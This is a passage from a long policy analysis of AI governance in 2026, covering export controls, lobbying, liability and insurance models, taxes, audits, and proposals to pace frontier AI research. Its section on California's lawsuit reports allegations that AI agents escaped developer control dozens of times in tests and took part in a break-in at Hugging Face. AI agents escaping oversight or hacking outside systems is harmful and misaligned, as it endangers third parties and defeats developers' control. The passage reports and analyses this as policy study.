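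Anthropic negotiated an end to the export controls on its Mythos and Fable models. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Fortune (2026). The company agreed to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) adds that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had also added safeguards. These safeguards are the nearest thing to a redesign in response to the order, but most of the published terms concern the company's conduct rather than the product.

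Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI, without an order of its own, replaced the open launch of GPT-5.6 with a preview for a few partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. The think tank has often opposed the administration, but the timing supports its argument.

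The episode shows that a government can stop the release of a frontier model within hours, using powers it already has. The company could also bear the cost. If Fable 5 would have brought in a quarter of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, nineteen days without it would have cost about $600 million, and less if customers used older models instead. Anthropic still made an operating profit that quarter and held a record share sale five months later.

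The power has limits. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because the model ran on computers under its control, but no government could recall a model that people had already downloaded. The order stopped sales but did not ban research, although it barred foreign employees from using the two models in their work. The legal basis is also narrow. An analysis in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a general permit system unless an existing statute or a new law supported it. Export controls avoid that problem only while the government can describe its concern as one about foreigners.

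The order also applied to only one company, so it was not a common rule, and a long ban would have had the same weakness as one company slowing down alone. OpenAI's restraint broadened the effect, but nobody outside the government can say what the standard now is. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. In October, according to *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's analysis, it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

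Secret standards weaken a company's incentive to be careful. A company that knows which test its model must pass can invest in passing it, but under a secret standard it may do better to invest in good relations with officials. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could approve a friendly company's model and hold back its competitor's. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over military use of Claude, so people were likely to suspect the government's motives, whatever its real reasons were.

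### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies also try to change the rules before they have to obey them. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the US federal government, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to their disclosures. Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on child safety and advertising, so it spent less than that on AI.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025 from backers who included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The group wants one national policy instead of separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. On the other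 side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

The $125 million is 125 times the maximum fine under the California law, which suggests that the donors were more worried about future laws than present ones. It is unclear how much the money achieves. After the industry objected to the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, the governor cut its maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times. Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties, so the result does not measure its success, but it does suggest that AI remains a political issue despite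 the spending.

Companies that lobby against a law may oppose all regulation or only that law. One way to tell is whether they would accept another law in its place. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that offered no federal rules in exchange, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Supporting that ban was close to opposing all rules. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Companies that ask for a single national law have a more reasonable case, since following fifty sets of requirements costs more than following one, but the request means little until they specify what the law should contain.

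Support for regulation can be self-interested too. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and Sacks accused it of regulatory capture, which means using regulation to hold back competitors. The law's revenue threshold exempts small companies from its main duties, which is evidence against the simplest version of this charge. It is more plausible that the law favors Anthropic over large rivals with weaker safety frameworks. Anthropic scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' ratings of these frameworks, so a law that requires them is easier for Anthropic to comply with. The share price study of the EU's AI Act, described earlier, found a similar advantage for companies with experience of European rules.

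Anthropic's response to the June order is a better test of its sincerity, because a rule had just hurt the company. It objected to the order but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Other companies seem to have moved in the same direction for less principled reasons. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by the end of June, some people in the industry wanted to return to the kind of regulation they had under President Biden. Many of them had backed Trump because he promised to leave AI alone.

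## Liability, insurance, taxes and disclosure

The laws described so far mostly tell AI companies what to publish, report or withhold. A government can also leave those decisions to the companies but make rushing more expensive. If a company had to pay for the harm it might do to outsiders, being careful could become more profitable than rushing. Courts, insurers, tax authorities and investors could each impose that cost, but only if they can measure the risk.

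### One release, three liability rules

Suppose a company can earn an extra $2 billion in profit by releasing a new model now. The release has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm to outsiders, so the expected harm is $5 billion. Spending $1 billion on safety work first would lower the chance to 0.1 percent and the expected harm to $0.5 billion. The company has $100 billion of assets, which is the most a court could collect. The table shows its expected profit in billions of dollars.

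| Liability | Release now | Safety work first | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Full | −3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Limited by the company's $100 billion of assets | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Without liability, the company releases the model now. With full liability, releasing now would cost it $5 billion on average, so it does the safety work first. If its assets limit what it can pay to $100 billion, a 1 percent chance of paying that amount costs it only $1 billion on average. The safety work would reduce that average by $0.9 billion but costs $1 billion. The company skips the work, even though doing it would spare outsiders $4.5 billion of expected harm.

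Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI, describes the same problem in Noema magazine. Once compensation would bankrupt a company, any further harm it causes doesn't affect its finances.

Each of the instruments below would change one of the numbers in the example.

| Instrument | What it charges for | Who measures it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence liability | Harm caused by carelessness | Courts | In force, hardly tested on AI agents |
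| Strict liability | Harm caused, even with care | Courts | Starting in the EU for defective AI products; a proposal for frontier AI in the US |
| Near-miss punitive damages | Worse harm that could have happened | Courts | Proposal |
| Compulsory insurance | Risk, through the premium | Insurers | Proposal |
| Tax on risk | Expected harm | Regulators | Proposal |
| Safety subsidy | Nothing; it pays for precautions | Public funders | Some research grants |
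| Disclosure to investors | Risk, through the cost of capital | Investors | In force for listed companies |
| Audits | Poor practice, if someone acts on the findings | Auditors | Mostly voluntary |
| Procurement conditions | Poor practice, through lost sales | Buyers | At each buyer's choice |

### Negligence and strict liability

In an ordinary US case, the victim has to prove that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the victim must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Courts don't accept "not building the system" as such a precaution. A court might well find a company negligent for skipping the $1 billion of safety work in the example if every other AI company did it. But if only the company's own researchers knew about the work, victims would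 struggle to prove negligence, and the company could expect to pay nothing.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. US law already applies this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities. In the Noema article *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and he wants the law to treat frontier AI development the same way.

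Strict liability gives companies a reason to develop new precautions. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes this as an advantage over negligence and detailed regulation, which are better at spreading methods that already work. Strict liability would also spare courts from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months.

Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. AI companies capture only part of the benefit they create, so making them pay for all the harm could stop releases that are good for society overall. Suppose the release in the example also brings the public $4 billion of benefits that the company can't charge for. Releasing now would then be worth $1 billion to society as a whole (2 + 4 − 5), but under full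 liability the company would lose $3 billion (2 − 5).

The objection is weaker when a good precaution exists. Releasing the product with the safety work is worth $4.5 billion to everyone combined, and full liability leads the company to choose that option. Without such a precaution, the public would lose a worthwhile product. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly instead of excusing the harm.

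The EU has gone further than the US. A directive it adopted in 2024 counts software, including AI, as a product, and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to apply strict liability for defective products. Victims still have to show a defect. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company if an AI agent broke into its systems.

In the US, some people who oppose other AI rules support liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. Courts have few precedents for deciding who pays when an AI agent causes damage, since both the developer and the user shape what it does.

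Two proposals in Congress would settle part of the liability question. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable under civil and criminal law for hacking by those agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

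### Charging for near misses

Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of a company that cannot pay. Weil's solution, first set out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is to charge for catastrophes before they happen. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, a payment on top of what the victims lost, for the worse outcome.

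Weil gives the example of an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving them. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient receives another $20 million.

A company deciding whether to use such a system would also consider how likely a near miss is. If the chance were one in ten, an award of $2 billion would cost the company only $200 million on average. To make the company pay for the whole risk, the court would have to raise the award to account for the cases in which nothing goes wrong.

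In the running example, suppose releasing now carries a 10 percent chance of a near miss, and the safety work lowers this to 1 percent. An award of $40 billion would add $4 billion to the expected cost of releasing now, on top of the $1 billion the company could expect to pay for a catastrophe. The total is $5 billion, the same as under full liability, so the company would do the safety work. If the chance of a near miss were below 4 percent, even an award of everything the company owns would leave its expected cost below the full expected harm.

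Weil acknowledges that near-miss damages would do little to deter a developer whose system is likely to give no warning before it causes a catastrophe. Companies could also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil would therefore have courts award the damages only where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That would be hard to judge, but a jury would at least know how the system had failed, unlike a regulator approving it in advance.

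US law is not close to allowing such awards. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts have never based them on harm that did not occur. Judges are also reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed the victims' losses, and in the drug trial they are 200 times those losses. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, and it would also let companies know the rule in advance.

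Even a perfect liability system would not hold a company responsible for the harm it causes by making its rivals hurry. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model that Chinese developers learn from, OpenAI speeds up in response, and OpenAI's next system causes a disaster. No court would make Meta pay for the damage. In Gan's model, making each company account for all the danger its own research adds removes only part of the extra risk from racing, because the companies still compete to be first.

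### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The case will test how far existing law can make an AI company pay for putting outsiders at risk. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes a legal version of the economic argument about externalities, saying that people who depend on the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

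Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing, ignored signs that AI agents had escaped, and put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

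The suit relies on a law against unfair and deceptive business practices and another that lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law requires a victim with large losses, which helps California because the intruders reached only five customer datasets at Hugging Face. The state asks for penalties, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it works.

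The penalties could be trivial or huge, depending on how the court counts violations. Each violation carries a $2,500 penalty per defendant. If the court treated 80 incidents as one violation each, two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, they would owe $5 billion.

Having to surrender profits would deter companies more if the penalty didn't depend on a disaster. In the running example, a state that took the $2 billion only after a catastrophe would add just $20 million to the expected cost of releasing now. If the state took the profit whenever it found that the company had skipped the safety work, releasing now would earn nothing, and the company would do the work. California's case is closer to the second approach because it concerns OpenAI's testing practices. But the July tests used experimental models, and a court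 may struggle to determine what profit came from them.

The court order might be the most expensive part. In the earlier example, a six-month release delay cost a company $15 billion in revenue. An order to stop certain tests until OpenAI could contain them might cause a similar delay, and it would affect only OpenAI.

The deception claim turns OpenAI's public statements about safety into promises the state can enforce, but other companies could protect themselves by promising less. The nuisance claim avoids this problem because it concerns the danger itself. It is also the part of the suit closest to Weil's proposal, although California hasn't asked for punitive damages for harm that might have happened.

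Florida had already sued OpenAI in June on ten claims, including product liability, negligence and public nuisance. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that the state wants to hold Altman himself liable. A manager who owns few shares, or who may leave before a disaster happens, has less to lose than the company does, so personal liability could affect decisions that a corporate fine would not.

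### Insurance

Insurance can bring forward the cost of a possible disaster, because the company pays a premium every year whether or not one happens. It can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs these two effects. Insurers can limit carelessness by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, charging more for risky behaviour or refusing cover. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

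AI companies already buy insurance for small accidents, such as a chatbot giving a client wrong information. Catastrophes are harder to insure. Trout notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The most cover any company can buy commercially is about $20 billion. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, and the disaster in the running example would use up almost half of it.

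Weil wants laws that make AI companies buy liability insurance before they train or release a powerful model, with more cover required for more dangerous abilities. The insurer would in effect decide whether a release could go ahead, because a company that could get neither insurance nor enough capital from investors would have to wait.

Suppose the law makes the company in the example buy $20 billion of insurance, which victims could claim in addition to the company's own $100 billion. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims, the premium is $200 million if the company releases now and $20 million if it does the safety work first. The company's expected profit is $0.80 billion if it releases now and $0.88 billion if it does the safety work first, so it does the work. But if the insurer can't tell whether the company has done the safety work and charges $200 million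 either way, doing the work first lowers expected profit to $0.70 billion. Releasing now still yields $0.80 billion, so the company releases now.

Compulsory insurance helps only if insurers can judge a developer's precautions. Car insurers can study millions of accidents, but AI insurers have no record of catastrophes to learn from. An insurer that had seen 50 AI releases without a disaster would still know very little about the risk, because 50 safe releases in a row would happen 61 percent of the time if each release carried a 1 percent risk, and 95 percent of the time if each carried a 0.1 percent risk.

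Trout still expects insurers to do better than AI companies, because insurers specialise in modelling rare events, have learned to charge more when they are unsure, and are made by regulators to prepare for bad years. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Trout also cites arguments against relying on insurers, including that some have set prices too low to win customers and that some policies have encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information.

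Another difficulty is that many AI losses may happen at once, whereas insurers normally count on customers having accidents at different times. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) points out that many businesses build on the same few models, so one fault could spread through whole industries. It suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These would give insurers more money to draw on, but the bond buyers would need an estimate of the risk too.

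Trout doubts that a suitable market will form by itself and proposes a law requiring a few major developers to carry insurance against catastrophes only. Ideally they would do so through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would bar them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. In a mutual, each developer helps pay for the others' disasters, so it has a reason to inspect its rivals and to object if they cut corners. Such inspection would be unusual in a race, and the companies might need protection from antitrust law to do it.

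### What nuclear liability law can teach

Nuclear power posed the same problem, because an accident could cost more than any company could pay. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance up to a limit and freed them from liability above it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed a similar arrangement for developers of frontier AI. They alone would be liable for catastrophes, whether or not they were at fault, up to a fixed amount.

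Exclusive liability simplifies claims and lets insurers concentrate their money on one policy per disaster. The limit keeps premiums affordable, and Trout argues that it sacrifices little because a company can never pay more than it has. His argument holds for a small company. In the running example, a start-up with $1 billion would expect to pay $10 million without insurance. With strict liability limited to $20 billion and insurance for the full amount, its premium would be $200 million.

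A rich company benefits from the limit. A $20 billion limit would cut the expected payment of the company with $100 billion from $1 billion to $0.2 billion. Anthropic had around $210 billion in cash after its share sale, so the same limit would protect it from most of what victims could otherwise collect. When Trout compared the companies' finances in mid-2025, it still seemed plausible that a $20 billion claim would bankrupt Anthropic.

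Weil opposes the nuclear model for a different reason. Nuclear operators had limited liability, but they also faced strict safety regulation, and engineers knew how to make a reactor safe. No regulator can write rules that would make a highly capable AI system safe, so Weil wants AI developers to stay liable for the largest risks. The nuclear model is more useful for working out how to compensate victims than how to prevent accidents.

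### Taxes, slower adoption and subsidies

A tax equal to the expected harm would lead to the same choices as full liability. The company in the running example would owe $5 billion if it released now and $0.5 billion if it did the safety work first, so it would do the work. Because it would pay in advance, its inability to cover a $500 billion disaster would no longer affect its decision. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, and the standard example is a carbon tax.

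Weil doubts that such a tax would work for AI. Nobody can measure how much danger one training run adds, whereas inspectors can measure carbon dioxide, and a tonne of it does about the same damage whoever emits it. If the regulator in the example missed the fault and estimated the risk at 0.1 percent, it would charge $0.5 billion either way, and the company would release now.

A government could tax something easier to measure, such as compute. A compute tax would make large models more expensive but would not reward precautions. With a flat tax of $1.5 billion, the company would earn $0.5 billion if it released now and lose $0.5 billion if it did the safety work first. Trout suggests that the government insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge each developer according to its risk. The premiums would act as a tax and could pay for safety research, but someone would still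 have to estimate the risk.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes an economic case for slowing the adoption of such technologies. In its model, a new technology raises productivity in many parts of the economy but may turn out to be dangerous, and businesses cannot always go back to the old one. Society learns about the danger over time, so it is best to start with limited use and expand faster as confidence grows. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake could do more damage.

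Businesses in the model adopt the technology too fast when they don't bear all the damage it causes. A single tax on using it helps but generally isn't enough, because the damage that falls on others varies by sector. A mistake by an AI system that runs a power grid, for instance, harms many more outsiders than a mistake by one that writes advertisements. A government might therefore have to tax or delay some uses more than others.

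The argument depends on learning from limited use. In the running example, suppose the company first offers its model only to low-risk customers. This costs $0.5 billion in profit but reveals nine out of ten dangerous faults in time to withdraw the model, so expected harm falls from $5 billion to $0.5 billion. Even with liability limited by its assets, the company would earn $1.4 billion on average, more than the $1 billion from releasing to everyone at once. But gradual adoption would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened before OpenAI had released the models involved.

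Subsidies could encourage safety work that companies skip because their liability is limited. The company with $100 billion of assets skips safety work because the work would lower its expected profit by $100 million, so a subsidy slightly above that would prevent $4.5 billion of expected harm. Without any liability, the subsidy would have to exceed $1 billion, so even imperfect liability greatly reduces the public money needed. The government would still need to check that the company did the work and wouldn't have done it without the subsidy.

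Making compute cheaper is a much less reliable way to help. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (McKay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between performance and safety. When the developers are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer if and only if extra resources improve performance faster than they improve safety. Many people in the field fear that this condition holds, and if it does, cheaper compute makes these developers less safe.

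In the same model, subsidising a single developer can make a disaster more likely. This often happens when the developer is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals. Subsidising a developer that is much more concerned usually helps, and a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Officials would find it hard to tell these cases apart, particularly when every applicant claims to be the responsible one. Paying for specific safety work avoids the need to choose a developer on this basis, although Gan's model suggests that racing companies would use part of the safety improvement to go faster.

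### Audits, investors and buyers

Tomei and colleagues describe four ways for markets to govern AI: insurance, auditing, procurement (how organisations choose what to buy) and due diligence (the checks investors make before they put in money). They don't think that markets alone can protect society. They argue that companies would behave better if buyers, insurers and investors had comparable information about the risks, which requires standard disclosures.

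They use a formula to show how risk enters an investment decision:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − λ × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the possible results vary, and λ (lambda) is how much the investor dislikes that variation. In the running example with liability limited by assets, releasing now has an expected return of $1 billion and a standard deviation of about $10 billion. The safety work lowers these to $0.9 billion and about $3.2 billion. An investor with a λ of only 0.02 would value releasing now at $0.8 billion and the safety work at about $0.84 billion, so would prefer the safety work, while an investor who ignored risk would prefer to release now.

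This is an argument for disclosure, because investors can press for the safety work only if they know about the danger. But the argument has limits, because investors with shares in many companies worry less about a disaster at one of them, and Tomei and colleagues think λ falls when there is excitement about AI.

A deeper weakness of disclosure is that, on its own, it doesn't make investors bear the risk, and they take a risk into account only if they expect to bear it. Without liability, releasing now earns $2 billion whether or not there is a catastrophe, so the standard deviation in the formula is zero. Even the most risk-averse investor would choose to release now after reading a full and honest account of the danger to everyone else.

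The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale devotes about 69,800 words, or 30 percent of its text, to risks, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus treats catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents as risks to Anthropic. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement", which no law requires, on how the company's products could harm other people.

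Such a statement would do little to change an investor's calculations directly, but victims could cite it in court as proof that the company knew of a danger, and insurers could use it to set premiums. Anthropic seems to expect something like this, because it warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Fear of litigation also gives companies a reason to disclose as little as possible, so voluntary statements are likely to be vague.

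An audit makes a company's disclosures more believable. Audits are becoming more common, since the White House Accord calls for them and Illinois will require them from 2028. But the audited company normally chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose a customer. An auditor who finds the 1 percent risk in the example also has no power to stop the release, so the finding matters only if a court, an insurer or a buyer responds to it.

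Buyers can respond most quickly, by refusing models that have not passed a check, as Hadfield and Freedman suggest. In the running example without liability, the company would do the safety work only if such buyers accounted for more than half of the $2 billion profit. With liability limited by the company's assets, just over 5 percent would be enough.

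## Limits on pace that bind every company in a country

An AI company that buys insurance, passes its audits and does its safety work still gains by finishing before its rivals. A limit on pace reduces that gain. Suppose a new model earns $30 billion a year until a rival matches it, and a company can finish three months earlier by rushing. Rushing then earns it an extra $7.5 billion. If a law makes every company spend $1 billion on safety tests, each model costs more, but rushing still earns the extra $7.5 billion. If a law bars every company from releasing such a model before a certain date, finishing before that date earns nothing extra. This is why audits barely slowed the race in Gan's model, while a common rule on research slowed it a great deal.

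Few proposals go as far as setting a fixed date. Most would limit research, where a small lead can grow because AI companies use their best models to help build the next ones.

### Four designs

| Limit | What someone has to measure | Who checks | Proposed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train or release | Whether a model is safe enough | A government agency, or auditors it licenses | Case by case |
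| Ceiling on risk | The chance of a catastrophe per month | Independent risk assessors | 1 percent a month |
| Cap on research compute | The share of compute that goes into improving capabilities | Auditors with access to the company's records | 15 percent |
| Waiting period | The time since a model finished training | Evaluators inside the company | 60 days to 9 months |

A licence that covered only releases would leave internal research as fast as before. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a popular version that goes further, in which a company halts development unless it can convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on impressions, under heavy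 pressure to let progress continue, and might approve dangerous work. Companies could also avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, because a bad result would weaken their case.

A ceiling on risk lets each company choose how to stay below it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, suggests a limit on existential risk of, for example, 1 percent a month. Companies would then have a reason to use algorithms that are safer but a tenth as efficient, which a plain speed limit would not give them. Even under this ceiling, if three companies each used their full 1 percent every month for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42 percent. The estimates are also easy to manipulate. Nobody can tell a monthly risk of 0.5 percent from one of 2 percent by observation, so companies would look for the most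 optimistic assessor. Lifland and colleagues think this design would be the best if officials ran it well, but the most vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials.

A cap on research compute does not require judging risk. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, convert the compute used on different chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The company would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In their example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

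Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress they expect once AI does most AI research, by about a year. By Gan's formula, cutting the research share from 50 to 15 percent would stretch an 18-month takeoff to about 25 months. The delay is limited because the cap is a percentage of a growing total. If compute doubles every six months, a 15 percent share in about 13 months will be as much compute as a 64 percent share is today. Westover suggests a fixed cap, such as a tenth of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026.

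A company could evade the cap by hiding chips or by labelling capability research as safety research. Larsen and Dean would count any computing job that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also helps safety. Lifland and colleagues' neater answer is to make companies spend at least 25 percent of their compute on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company gains little by disguising capability research as safety research if its rivals can read the results.

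A waiting period stops a company from using its newest models for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes this from a freeze, which bans the use of any model above a fixed level of capability. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of about nine months, and Westover suggests six. A model's age is easier to check than its safety, but a company could get around the wait by releasing a series of small upgrades that don't count as new models, or by having a new model write training data for an old one. Evaluators would also have to decide which uses count as research, and asking a model to fix a bug in training software would probably count.

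A waiting period that stops only a model's developer from using it for research has another gap. If Anthropic sold a model to the public during its waiting period, OpenAI could use that model for research before Anthropic could. The rule would also have to cover customers who build frontier models.

elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because caps slow research immediately, while waiting periods have more lasting effects.

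### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which outlines a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
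4. Companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. The government paces the frontier by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The requirements for risk assessments, tests and evaluators govern procedure, and only the waiting period and the power to block models limit pace. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic made a similar complaint about the June export controls.

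The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, Amodei's term for AI models that build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. AI companies already use models for small parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data, so a ban would need to define precisely how much of it models may do. A wait avoids the need for that definition by slowing the whole cycle.

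Amodei again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports his view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei would hold companies liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, whereas Weil proposes strict liability.

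The proposed wait would cause a modest delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates it at about two months for the full automation of AI research and three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

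Anthropic also took two steps alone, according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones, and it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic keeps it up. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström called the promise "so lame" that he could hardly find words for it.

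Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, to $98.85. This is a more direct test than the September trading because Anthropic itself announced a delay. But the delay was tiny, and one morning's trading can reflect other news. Investors may also have thought that a law slowing every company would suit Anthropic.

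Unlike the September call, the November plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Lifland supports the plan's risk assessments, tests and evaluators, and finds its wait promising but too short. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible. The Democrats' victory in November may help the plan, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any AI law must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

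### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In October, he had made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as frontier AI. Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

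Today's leading AI companies could well gain from a slowdown that applied equally to all of them. Suppose each spends $10 billion on a new model every six months, mainly to keep up with the others. If a law makes them all wait nine months between models, each saves almost $7 billion a year and keeps its position. They would lose some sales if customers bought less AI, but the saving gives them a selfish reason to support the law.

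The law may also protect the leaders' lead, depending on which companies it covers. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that a follower can train a model as good as the best one about six months later, at a fraction of the cost. If a high threshold for coverage meant the law delayed only the leaders, by five months, a follower that did its own research could cut that gap to one month. A follower that mostly copies would stay about six months behind, since it cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. If a lower threshold meant the law slowed followers as much as leaders, the gap would stay the same for both kinds of follower.

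The draft's threshold is low, a tenth of the one in California's law, which also has a revenue test. Because the threshold is a fixed number of calculations, it would also cover more companies every year as computing gets cheaper, which supports Sacks's use of "eventually". The procedural rules would burden small companies most. If evaluators and audits cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 10 percent of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million.

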